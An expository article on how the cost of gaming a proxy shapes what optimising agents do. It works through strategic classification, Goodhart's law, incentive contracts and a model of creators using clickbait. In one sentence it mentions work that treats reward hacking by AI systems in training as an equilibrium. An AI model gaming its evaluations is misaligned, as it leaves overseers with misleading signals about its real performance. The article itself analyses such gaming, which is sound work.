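# How the cost of gaming a proxy changes what optimising agents produce

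## Proxies, gaming and what gaming costs

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for a target, the thing people care about but find harder to measure. Banks use credit scores to judge who will repay a loan, schools use test results to judge who has learned the material, and video platforms use clicks to guess which films viewers will value. An agent is any person, firm or AI system that chooses its actions to score well on the proxy. It can usually do so either by improvement, which raises the proxy by raising the target, or by gaming, which raises the proxy without changing the target. Many papers call gaming "manipulation".

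A platform might recommend whichever videos attract the most clicks. A film-maker can then get more clicks by making a better film, or by giving the same film a more lurid thumbnail, the small still image that viewers see before they click. The click count alone does not show which the film-maker did.

YouTube says it ran into this problem in 2011. In its example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%. Views were the old proxy, so the drop does not show how much better off viewers were. YouTube also uses watch time in the tests it offers creators. According to its *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can compare up to three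 versions, and the winner is the one with the most watch time rather than the highest click rate. Watch time is still a proxy. YouTube concedes that people sometimes regret what they stayed up watching, and it now also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Clicks, watch time, shares and replies are together called engagement.

Whether an action is gaming depends on the target. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who sorts test preparation into seven types: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three. Cheating is plainly gaming. Reallocation, where a teacher moves lesson time towards the topics on the test, is improvement if the target is those topics and gaming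 if it is the whole subject.

### Wasteful, harmful and deceptive gaming

Wasteful gaming uses up the agent's own effort or money but harms nobody else. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The family would be poorer and the child would have learned nothing, but nobody else would be worse off unless the school ranked its applicants wrongly as a result.

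Harmful gaming lowers the value of the product. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations with both quality and tricks such as clickbait or sensational language. The tricks raise engagement but reduce the content's value to the viewer. A video can be high in both quality and tricks, and enough tricks make even a high-quality video worse than not watching. A trick can be costless to its creator and still do the viewer considerable harm, so "costless gaming" in this subject means costless to the agent.

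Deceptive gaming misleads whoever is judging. In *Separating Clicks from Baits*, Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026) collected 2,843 YouTube videos from eight countries and found that 1,359 had misleading thumbnails, which exaggerated, made false promises or did not match the video. These videos had more than 7.6 billion views in total, an average of about 5.6 million each. This shows that misleading videos can reach large audiences, but not how common they are, because the researchers sought them out and aimed for a balanced set.

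The categories overlap. A false thumbnail deceives viewers and also wastes their time. A video that relies on compulsive viewing may harm people without hiding anything from them. Once the school expects every family to buy unread books, it can adjust for them and is no longer deceived. But the waste continues, because a family that stopped buying the extra books would look worse than it is.

### What a gaming cost consists of

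A gaming cost is whatever an agent gives up to game a proxy. Often this is effort, as when a job applicant spends an hour memorising interview answers instead of learning the work. Kleinberg and Raghavan give each agent a fixed budget of effort rather than a cost per hour, and they note that the two descriptions are in a sense equivalent, since for any cost per hour, some budget produces the same behaviour.

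Money is the most visible part of the cost of gaming, as when a restaurant pays people to write favourable reviews. The cost can also be lost value. In one example from Hardt and colleagues, a spammer who deletes a link to malicious software may get past the filter, but the message no longer serves the spammer's purpose.

Finding out what the rule rewards is also part of the cost of gaming it. Many models assume that everyone knows this already, but *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for agents who may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another. A judge can make the rule harder to learn by keeping it secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy lasts, because outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions, and while it lasts it favours insiders.

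Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so even a harsh penalty deters little where detection is rare. YouTube has a policy on misleading thumbnails, but people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, which Naveed and colleagues say makes manual review infeasible. Platforms rely instead on limited automated tools and user reports, and the researchers judge that neither fully solves the problem.

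Finally, some people dislike lying and will pass up a gain to avoid it. Economists can include this reluctance in the agent's payoff as a cost, so a false statement can be costly even when it takes no effort.

### Level, relative price and spread

"Gaming is cheap" can mean several things, one of which is that the absolute cost is low compared with the stakes, or how much the agent gains from a higher proxy. A $50 thumbnail is worth buying only if the extra clicks bring in more than $50.

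The cost of gaming relative to improvement matters when the agent chooses between the two. Suppose the $50 thumbnail brings 5,000 clicks and a $2,000 reshoot brings 20,000. Gaming then costs one cent per click and improvement costs ten. If both prices double, the ratio stays the same, but doing nothing becomes more attractive. Immorlica and colleagues assume that, for a user who would watch either way, tricks are always the cheaper way to gain an extra unit of engagement.

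The spread of the cost across agents matters whenever the judge compares them. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the proxy as

x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the agent's "natural action", the score it would produce if nobody rewarded the score; β is the reward per point of proxy; m is the ease of gaming common to all agents; and γ is the agent's own gaming ability. The formula follows because an agent that inflates its score by b points gains βb and incurs a gaming cost of b²/(2mγ), and the difference is greatest at b = mβγ.

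Suppose two websites have natural scores of 10 and 12, and mβ equals 4. If both have a gaming ability of 1, they end up at 14 and 16, and a search engine still ranks them correctly. If the weaker site has a gaming ability of 2, it reaches 18 and overtakes the better one. Doubling m makes gaming easier for everyone. This leaves the ranking correct in the equal case (18 against 20) but makes the error larger in the unequal case (26 against 20). *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds the same pattern in a more general signalling model. As stakes rise or gaming gets easier, the proxy becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

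### Sorting and motivating

Judges use proxies to sort agents by qualities that are already fixed, and to motivate agents to produce more of the target. The same test can do both, but gaming damages sorting and motivation in different ways.

Suppose two students would score 60 and 80 on a test, and coaching in test technique adds 10 points to each. A university can still identify the stronger student, because the scores are now 70 and 90. A government that introduced the test so that pupils would learn more has gained nothing, and the test has reduced learning if the coaching took time away from study. Suppose instead that the test leads both students to learn enough new material to add 10 points, and the weaker one also cheats for another 25. Both students have learned more, but the test ranks them in the wrong order because the weaker one scores 95 and the stronger one 90.

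*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* is a model of pure sorting. The judge wants an accurate estimate of each agent's natural action. Gaming produces nothing useful, and the judge does not count the effort agents spend on it. Models in which job applicants use costly education to signal an ability they already have are also models of sorting. Kleinberg and Raghavan study how to motivate agents. Their evaluator wants the agent to put effort into particular activities, such as studying, but can see only the resulting scores. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators also choose how good their content will be.

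A measure that no agent could influence would be excellent for sorting agents, provided it tracked the target, but useless for motivating them. As Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, a rule that behaviour cannot affect gives nobody a reason to improve, just as it gives nobody a reason to game it.

### Tests, contests and equilibrium

A threshold test accepts every agent whose proxy score reaches a fixed level. One agent's acceptance doesn't reduce another's chances, and scoring above that level brings no extra benefit.

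In a contest, only the agent or few agents with the highest proxy scores win. The score an agent needs therefore depends on its rivals' scores, and a small lead can win the whole prize. Competition for the single slot at the top of a recommendation page is an example.

A best response is the action that leaves an agent best off, given the rule and what other agents do. When the rule is a threshold test, an agent can find its best response mostly by comparing the cost of reaching the threshold with the reward for reaching it.

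An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. In contests, these strategies often have to be random. Suppose two creators compete for a prize worth 1 and each spends 0.3. Each wins half the time and nets 0.2 on average. This is not an equilibrium, because either could spend 0.31, win for certain and net 0.69. Other fixed pairs of spending levels fail for similar reasons, so the creators must choose their spending at random in equilibrium.

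### Goodhart's law

The usual summary of this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces that wording to Strathern (1997). The "target" in the law is something people aim at, so it corresponds to the proxy in this subject. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was about policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

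Neither wording covers how the damage depends on the cost of gaming. Some later work makes the law more precise, but it concerns how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed, not how costly it is for an agent to widen that gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often very large gaps occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the gap is statistically independent of the goal, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare.

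In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model the cost of gaming. A statistician fits a prediction formula to old data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes the formula. New agents inflate their data to get a higher prediction. If the formula has one feature with weight w, an agent who inflates that feature by a gains wa at a cost of ca²/2. The agent's best choice is a = w/c, which makes the prediction too high by w²/c.

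With w = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the agent inflates the feature by 2, which makes the prediction 1.2 too high and costs the agent 0.6. Halving c to 0.15 raises the inflation to 4, the error to 2.4 and the agent's total cost to 1.2. The total cost rises despite the lower c because the agent games the feature so much more.

In this model everyone faces the same cost and inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can correct the error by subtracting 1.2 (or 2.4) from every prediction. The predictions are then as good as before. The agents gain nothing overall from manipulation, but they keep incurring its cost because anyone who stopped would still face the deduction.

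### The strategic classification model

Computer scientists usually study gaming with a model that Hardt and colleagues set out in 2015. In it, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant sees the rule and may then change his features. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A cost function c(x, y) gives the cost of changing features x into features y. The Contestant's best response is to change his features only if he would otherwise be rejected and some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. The Jury moves first, which makes this a Stackelberg game, and picks the rule that will be most accurate after the Contestant responds.

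Suppose each household book costs 0.05, on a scale where admission is worth 2, and the school wants families who would own at least 100 books even if admission didn't depend on it. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, but not 40, which would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 61 or more books gets in. If it sets the bar at 139, only the families it wants get in, because a family that starts with 100 buys 39 more and a family that starts with 99 gives up. The school's accuracy is perfect again, but many of the families it wanted must now buy books to get in. At half the price per book, the bar has to rise to 179. If books are free, no bar works, since every family can reach any number.

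Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs that includes this one. For arbitrary cost functions, the problem is computationally intractable in general. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate and there was little gaming.

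The basic model covers only sorting. It scores the Jury's decision against the Contestant's original features, so admitting a student who responded to the rule by becoming a better student would count as a mistake. Some recent versions let the true label change as well. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) trains a classifier to account for real improvement and compares it with a standard one on five datasets. On all five, a higher share of the agents who changed their features really improved, although on four, fewer agents responded. Such a classifier needs an estimate of how changes in features affect true qualifications. The paper argues that where this is hard to learn, it is safer to assume that every change is gaming than to assume that nobody will respond.

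## How a single agent divides effort between gaming and improvement

When an agent can both game and improve, and only needs to reach a fixed threshold, lowering the cost of gaming usually makes it improve less. How much less depends on how quickly costs rise with effort, and under some conditions the agent improves just as much or more.

### Splitting effort to reach a threshold

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose score is one point below the lender's threshold. The applicant's options include raising their income, at a cost of 0.8 per point, and overstating their assets, at a cost of 0.2 per point. These costs exclude the risk of detection, which the paper adds to the cost of lying. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant.

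If costs are linear, each further point costs the same as the last, and the applicant uses only the cheaper route. The applicant therefore overstates assets by a full point, at a cost of 0.2, and doesn't raise income. The applicant would do the same if overstating assets cost 0.79 per point, but at 0.81 would only raise income. A small change in the gaming cost can therefore switch the agent from one route to the other, while a much larger one, such as a fall from 0.7 to 0.1, may only reduce the agent's total cost.

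Costs often rise with effort instead. A small exaggeration may need only a wrong number on a form, while a large one needs forged bank statements. Suppose x points of gaming cost c_G·x^a/a and y points of improvement cost c_I·y^a/a, where a is greater than 1. The next point of gaming then costs c_G·x^(a−1), and the next point of improvement costs c_I·y^(a−1). If one of these were lower, the applicant could save by shifting a little effort towards it. At the best split they are equal, which gives

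x/y = (c_I/c_G)^(1/(a−1)).

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* derives the same rule for any number of features. With unit costs of 0.8 for improvement and 0.2 for gaming, the ratio of gaming to improvement is 4 when a = 2, so the applicant gains 0.8 of a point by gaming and 0.2 by improvement. When a = 1.5, costs rise more slowly and the ratio is 16. The table shows how much of the one-point gap the applicant closes by improvement as the cost of gaming falls.

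| Unit cost of gaming | Improvement, a = 1.5 | Improvement, a = 2 | Improvement, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Improvement vanishes in every column when gaming is free, but it falls much faster when costs are close to linear.

A lender who cannot raise the cost of lying could instead give more points for real income, but this has a limited effect. With a = 2, doubling the points for each unit of improvement raises improvement only from 0.2 to 0.25 units. Quadrupling them returns it to 0.2, because the applicant then needs so little improvement to reach the threshold. To get more improvement, the lender has to raise the threshold as well.

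### Work that nobody measures

An agent can also raise a proxy by neglecting parts of the job that the proxy misses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better.

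In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, which the school can measure, and into higher-order thinking, which it cannot. Suppose another unit of basic-skills teaching is worth v₁ to the school, another unit of higher-order teaching is worth v₂, and each extra unit of the former leads the teacher to drop d units of the latter. If the test has no measurement error, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

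v₁ − d·v₂.

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and d is 0.5, the school should pay 0.5 per unit, half of what basic skills are worth. If higher-order teaching is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, and the school would want to penalise good scores. Teachers could easily lower scores on purpose, so the school's best option may be to offer no reward, even though it measures basic skills perfectly. Measurement error further weakens the case for strong rewards, because it makes pay depend partly on luck and teachers want compensation for the risk.

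Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor is an extreme case. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor does it, and a careless job is worthless. The contractor cares only about the total hours worked, not how they divide between speed and care, so any bonus for speed leads them to put all their effort into speed. A fixed price works better because the contractor doesn't mind working a certain number of hours and will divide them as the homeowner asks. This argument depends heavily on the contractor being willing to work without a bonus, since a fixed price would otherwise buy nothing.

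The same reasoning covers an agent who can manipulate the measure itself. Suppose an employer gains 1 from each unit of real work, and the employee has the quadratic costs used above (a = 2), with unit costs of 0.8 for work and 0.2 for gaming. The employer must compensate the employee for all effort, including effort wasted on gaming. If gaming were impossible, the best reward would be 1 per point. With gaming, it is 0.2, and it falls to 0.11 if the unit cost of gaming halves. A low cost of gaming is therefore a reason for weak incentives, even when there are no unmeasured tasks.

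Another remedy is to split the work between agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchise holders kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that franchise holders look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas managers with large sales bonuses might neglect it. This pattern in contracts fits the theory but does not show how much managers would neglect. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to the training of AI systems.

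### When changing the weights is enough

A judge can sometimes get the effort it wants without weakening incentives, by changing how much each measure counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when this is possible. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Cheating and copying are then the fastest ways to raise either mark alone. But if the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student spends all the available time studying. If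 the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade, so the student cheats. The student studies whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

Whether such weights exist depends on how long it takes to replace an hour of studying. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to get the same marks, which is longer than an hour. In general, if studying adds s_T and s_H points per hour to the test and homework, and gaming adds g_T and g_H, suitable weights exist when

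s_T/g_T + s_H/g_H ≥ 1.

If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, the sum is only 0.8. No weights will make this student study, because 48 minutes of cheating and copying can replace an hour of studying, leaving 12 minutes to raise the marks further. A more complicated formula won't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a simple weighted sum can elicit any pattern of effort that any other rule rewarding higher marks can.

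A further measure can help if studying raises it and gaming it takes separate effort. Suppose the teacher adds an oral exam. An hour of studying also adds 2 points to this exam, and an hour of a separate form of cheating adds 5. Matching the effect of an hour of studying on both exams now takes 72 minutes of cheating, so suitable weights exist again. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly suggest that a platform could rank restaurants by both reviews and visits, because a restaurant must pay separately for fake reviews and fake visitors, while better food raises both measures.

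These results assume that the teacher knows how effort turns into marks and that every hour is equally hard for the student. If each activity gets harder the more the student does of it, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* implies that the student will put some effort into every activity that raises the grade. If the burden of each activity is the square of the effort spent on it, and the test and homework have equal weight, the student who gains 2 points from studying and 1.5 from each form of dishonesty would spend only 40% of their effort on studying.

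### When gaming may fail

In the classroom example, cheating always works. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies agents whose gains from gaming and improvement are uncertain. Each action has a fixed cost, and gaming costs less than improvement but tends to add fewer points. An agent chooses gaming, improvement or neither by comparing how much each action would raise its chance of passing with the action's cost.

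Suppose passing is worth 1. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 80 points, while improvement adds between 40 and 80, with every amount in each range equally likely. The agent's choice then depends on how many points it is below the threshold and on the cost of improvement.

| Cost of improvement | Agents who game | Agents who improve | Agents who do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | less than 8 points short | 8 to 68 points short | more than 68 points short |
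| 0.5 | less than 24 points short, or 56 to 64 | 24 to 56 points short | more than 64 points short |
| 0.75 | less than 64 points short | none | more than 64 points short |

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under mild conditions, these three patterns are the only ones possible. In all three, agents just below the threshold choose gaming, because even a small gain will probably get them over it. When improvement has a moderate cost, some agents further away also choose gaming. Improvement might get them over the threshold, but the chance is too small to justify its cost, while gaming costs little enough to be worth trying.

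Even when gaming costs nothing, the risk that it will fail can lead some agents to improve. If improvement costs 0.3, agents between 24 and 56 points short still improve. If it costs 0.5 or more, no agent does better by improving than by gaming.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also show that, under further assumptions about the distribution of scores, a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. If improvement is easy enough that some agents choose it, the higher threshold makes both qualified and unqualified agents improve more. Unqualified agents also game less, but qualified agents game more, because some who would have passed without effort no longer do. If improvement is too hard for anyone to choose, raising the threshold produces none.

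They also simulated these responses using real credit-score distributions. Unqualified borrowers improved more when the lender anticipated their behaviour, especially in groups that started with few qualified borrowers. The simulation shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The researchers cite evidence that genuine improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but in the simulation it adds 0.45 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 300 to 850, 45 points is about 8% of the range, rather than the 45% used in the simulation.

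### Substitutes and fixed thresholds

In the loan example, a lower gaming cost reduces improvement because the applicant only has to reach a threshold, so each point gained by gaming replaces one gained by improvement. Without a threshold, this need not happen. Suppose an employer pays 0.16 for every point, and the employee has quadratic costs with unit costs of 0.8 for improvement and 0.2 for gaming. The employee improves by 0.2 and games by 0.8, as the loan applicant did. If the gaming cost halves, gaming doubles to 1.6 but improvement stays at 0.2, whereas the loan applicant's improvement would fall to 0.11. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's benchmark case, in which doing more of one task does not make another harder. Improvement does fall if both activities use the same limited hours, or if the employer reacts to the extra gaming by cutting the reward.

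Effort on one task may make another easier or more worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the school should reward test results more strongly. Gaming and quality can also be complements, as when a creator who adds clickbait needs better content to keep viewers from leaving.

A lender can offset a lower cost of gaming by raising the threshold. If the unit cost of gaming in the loan example halves to 0.1, raising the threshold so that the applicant is 1.8 points short instead of 1 keeps improvement at 0.2. This increases the applicant's total cost of qualifying from 0.08 to 0.144. Once the unit cost of gaming falls below about 0.013, this no longer works, because a threshold high enough to preserve the improvement would cost more to reach than the loan is worth, and the applicant would give up.

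*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models a population in which institutions can change their standards while users change their behaviour. When institutions with a medium standard become able to resist faking, unqualified users have a reason to improve, because those institutions will then accept them. Institutions with a high standard reject these users even after they improve, so stopping gaming encourages improvement only if users can meet the standard by improving.

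Lowering the cost of gaming can also increase improvement by an agent who would otherwise have given up. Suppose a loan applicant is two points short and faces quadratic costs. Closing the gap through improvement alone would cost 1.6, more than the loan is worth, so without gaming the applicant does nothing. If the unit cost of gaming falls to 1.33, it becomes just worthwhile to qualify by improving by 1.25 points and gaming the other 0.75. Further falls in the cost of gaming reduce improvement, which drops to 0.4 points when the unit cost is 0.2.

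### When improvement lasts

Many agents face the same judge repeatedly. A student who learns algebra can use it again in next year's exam, while one who copies answers has to copy again. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) models this by letting a fixed share of each kind of effort carry over to the next round. The agent cares about its total score over all rounds.

In the linear loan example, suppose the applicant needs a new loan every year, and that improvement lasts but the applicant has to lie again for each loan. Gaming costs 0.2 a year and improvement costs 0.8 once, so they cost the same over four years, and improvement costs less over five or more. If a tenth of the improvement wears off each year and the applicant has to replace it, improvement costs less only over seven years or more.

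An agent that gives less weight to the future finds improvement less attractive, because most of the effort comes at the start. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models both this discounting and the gradual loss of what the agent has gained. It shows that a series of tests that become harder and offer larger rewards can elicit improvement in strictly more cases than a single test can.

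This advantage depends on the effects of gaming wearing off sooner than those of improvement. A forged degree that no employer checks can last as long as a real one. If gaming takes no effort, neither does repeating it, so the applicant in the loan example would never choose to improve, however many years the loans continued.

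## Free gaming in a contest for attention

A loan applicant who can lie for free has no reason to raise their income, but creators who compete for recommendations may behave quite differently. In the model from *Clickbait vs. Quality*, free gaming can leave the quality of what people watch as high as it would be if the platform ranked by quality itself, while a moderate cost of gaming lowers quality.

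### The game between creators

Two or more creators each make one item, such as a video or a post. Each chooses a level of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g. The game has four stages:

1. The creators choose q and g at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.
2. A user arrives. The creators know how much gaming users in general will tolerate, but not which user this will be.
3. The platform ignores every item that this user would rather not watch, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. It breaks ties at random.
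4. The user watches the item if it is at least as good as doing something else, which is worth 0.

In Immorlica and colleagues' model, a creator receives 1 if the user watches their item and nothing otherwise. The creator pays the same production cost upfront either way, so creators whose items aren't watched don't recover that cost.

Quality and gaming both raise engagement, but gaming makes the item worse for the user. In one of the paper's examples, Twitter's ranking counts retweets without distinguishing plain ones from quote retweets, where the user adds a comment. A creator can get more quote retweets by making a post offensive, which may take only a few words, while getting more plain retweets takes better content, which may require hours of fact-checking.

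Immorlica and colleagues prove some results for general costs and preferences, but most of their comparisons use a linear version:

engagement = q + g

user's utility = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg.

Here γ is the cost of a unit of gaming when a unit of quality costs 1. The paper assumes that γ is at least 0 and below 1, so gaming costs less than quality. The user's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is what the user would get from an item with no quality and no gaming.

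### Two creators and identical users

Suppose there are two creators, and every user has t = 1 and α = 0. Each user's utility from an item is then q − g, so users accept an item only if its quality q is at least as high as its gaming g.

A creator who wants an engagement of 0.8 when γ = 0.5 could use quality alone, at a cost of 0.8. Replacing a quarter of that quality with gaming (q = 0.6, g = 0.2) lowers the cost to 0.7, and an equal split (q = 0.4, g = 0.4) lowers it to 0.6. Using q = 0.3 and g = 0.5 would cost only 0.55, but the user would refuse to watch. The creator therefore minimises the cost of any level of engagement by setting g equal to q, at a total cost of (1 + γ)q.

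The creators still have to decide how much of both to produce. As in the earlier example of two creators competing for a prize, no fixed pair of choices is stable. In equilibrium, each creator picks q at random, with every value between 0 and 1/(1 + γ) equally likely.

When γ = 0.5, this range runs from 0 to 0.67. A creator who picks q = 0.4 wins when the rival picks anything lower, which happens 60% of the time. The item costs 0.6, so the creator breaks even on average. Creators break even across the range: q = 0.2 wins 30% of the time and costs 0.3, while q = 0.67 always wins and costs 1. A creator who went above 0.67 would pay more without winning more often.

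Leaving out the gaming doesn't help either. An item with q = 0.4 and no gaming has an engagement of only 0.4. It beats the rival 30% of the time but costs 0.4, so the creator would lose 0.1 on average.

The user watches the more engaging of the two items. Because g equals q in both, this is also the item with the higher quality. The higher of two random draws between 0 and some maximum averages two thirds of that maximum, so the expected quality of what the user watches is

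(2/3)/(1 + γ).

| Unit cost of gaming (γ) | Highest quality chosen | Average spending on quality, per creator | Average spending on gaming, per creator | Expected quality watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

### Why a higher gaming cost lowers quality

On average, each creator spends 0.5 whatever gaming costs, so together they spend as much as the recommendation is worth. An item with almost no quality and almost no gaming costs almost nothing to make and almost never wins, so its expected profit is about zero. Creators choose at random only between equally profitable options, so every other option in the range must also have an expected profit of zero. Each creator wins half the time and receives 1 for winning, so to make zero profit each must spend 0.5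 on average.

Changing γ therefore affects what creators spend their money on, but not how much they spend. Users accept a unit of gaming only if a unit of quality comes with it, so creators in effect buy the two as a pair, which costs 1 + γ. When gaming gets more expensive, they can afford fewer pairs.

Suppose a recommendation is worth $1,000, so that each creator spends $500 on average. If clickbait is free, all $500 goes into the video. If γ is 0.5, about $333 goes into the video and $167 into clickbait. Neither creator can save the $167 by giving up clickbait, because the rival's item would then be more engaging for the same money.

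A platform that could observe quality and rank by it would remove the reason to game. Each creator would then choose a quality between 0 and 1 at random, and the user would watch an item with an expected quality of 0.67. Free gaming leads to the same quality. Every creator adds as much gaming as users will accept, which doubles the engagement of both items but doesn't change which one comes first, so creators still compete on quality and spend all their money on it. The user is worse off, however, because the added gaming cancels out the benefit of the quality.

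The loan applicant responds differently from creators because the lender's threshold is fixed and lies can replace income without limit. Creators have no fixed score to reach, and an item that is all gaming gets no viewers.

### When gaming costs more than quality

The paper does not cover values of γ above 1, but the same reasoning applies. Gaming then takes more effort than quality to add the same engagement, so creators stop gaming and put all their effort into quality. They choose their quality level at random between 0 and 1, and the expected quality watched returns to 0.67.

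Quality therefore falls from 0.67 towards 0.33 as γ rises from 0 to 1, then jumps back to 0.67 once γ exceeds 1. At exactly 1, creators are indifferent between quality and any mix that users will accept, so quality could be anywhere between the two figures. The damage is greatest when gaming costs slightly less than quality, because creators still choose to game and gaming takes up almost half their spending.

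A small increase in the cost of gaming can therefore lower expected quality even when a large one would raise it. At γ = 0.2, expected quality is 0.56. Raising γ to 0.7 reduces it to 0.39, while raising γ to 1.2 increases it to 0.67.

Creators drop gaming all at once because the costs are linear. As another extension beyond the paper, suppose that an item costs q² + γg², so each extra unit of quality or gaming costs more than the last. Creators still set g equal to q while γ is below 1, but above 1 they reduce gaming gradually as γ rises.

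| γ | Expected quality watched, linear costs | Expected quality watched, quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

With quadratic costs, ranking by quality would give 0.80. Quality is again lowest at an intermediate gaming cost, but it falls less and recovers more slowly as that cost rises. Even when γ is 9, creators game a little, because the first small amount costs almost nothing.

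### What Theorems 3, 4 and 5 prove

Theorem 3 compares items in the same equilibrium, at a given gaming cost. If users are identical and gaming is not free, an item with more gaming has at least as much quality as an item with less. This holds for general costs and preferences, not only linear ones. A creator who wants to win at the lowest cost provides only the minimum quality that users will accept with a given amount of gaming, and that minimum rises as gaming increases.

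The theorem excludes free gaming because items that nobody watches could then break the pattern. With three creators, for example, there is an equilibrium in which one produces nothing and the other two compete as before. If gaming has any cost, the inactive creator will not game. If gaming is free, this creator could publish an item with a lot of gaming and no quality.

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that gaming and quality are complements rather than substitutes. Economists usually call two goods complements if people buy less of one when the price of the other rises. Quality and gaming meet this test while γ is below 1. When γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the two-creator example, average quality and average gaming both fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Once γ passes 1, creators replace gaming with quality, so the two become substitutes.

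Theorem 4 shows that, in the linear model with identical users, the expected quality watched falls as the gaming cost γ rises from 0 towards 1. The proof shows that a higher γ makes a creator's quality more likely to be below any given level, so the average quality of the better item also falls. In the two-creator example, the chance that a creator's quality is below 0.3 is 30% when gaming is free and 45% when γ is 0.5. The paper uses this result to argue that platforms should publish their ranking rules, because creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them.

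Theorem 5 shows that, under the same assumptions, ranking by engagement never produces higher expected quality than ranking by quality, and produces equal expected quality only if gaming is free. With a mixed audience, even free gaming does not guarantee equal quality. The paper treats ranking by quality as an idealised benchmark, because platforms often cannot observe quality directly.

Both theorems apply to any number of creators. If there are P of them and α is 0, the paper's equilibrium gives an expected quality of

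P/((2P − 1)(1 + γt)).

With free gaming, the quality of the winning item is 0.67 for two creators, 0.53 for ten, and close to 0.5 for very many. More competition lowers the winning item's quality because the creators still spend 1 in total but divide it among more items. Costly gaming lowers quality by the same proportion for any number of creators. When t is 1, setting γ to 0.5 removes a third of the quality.

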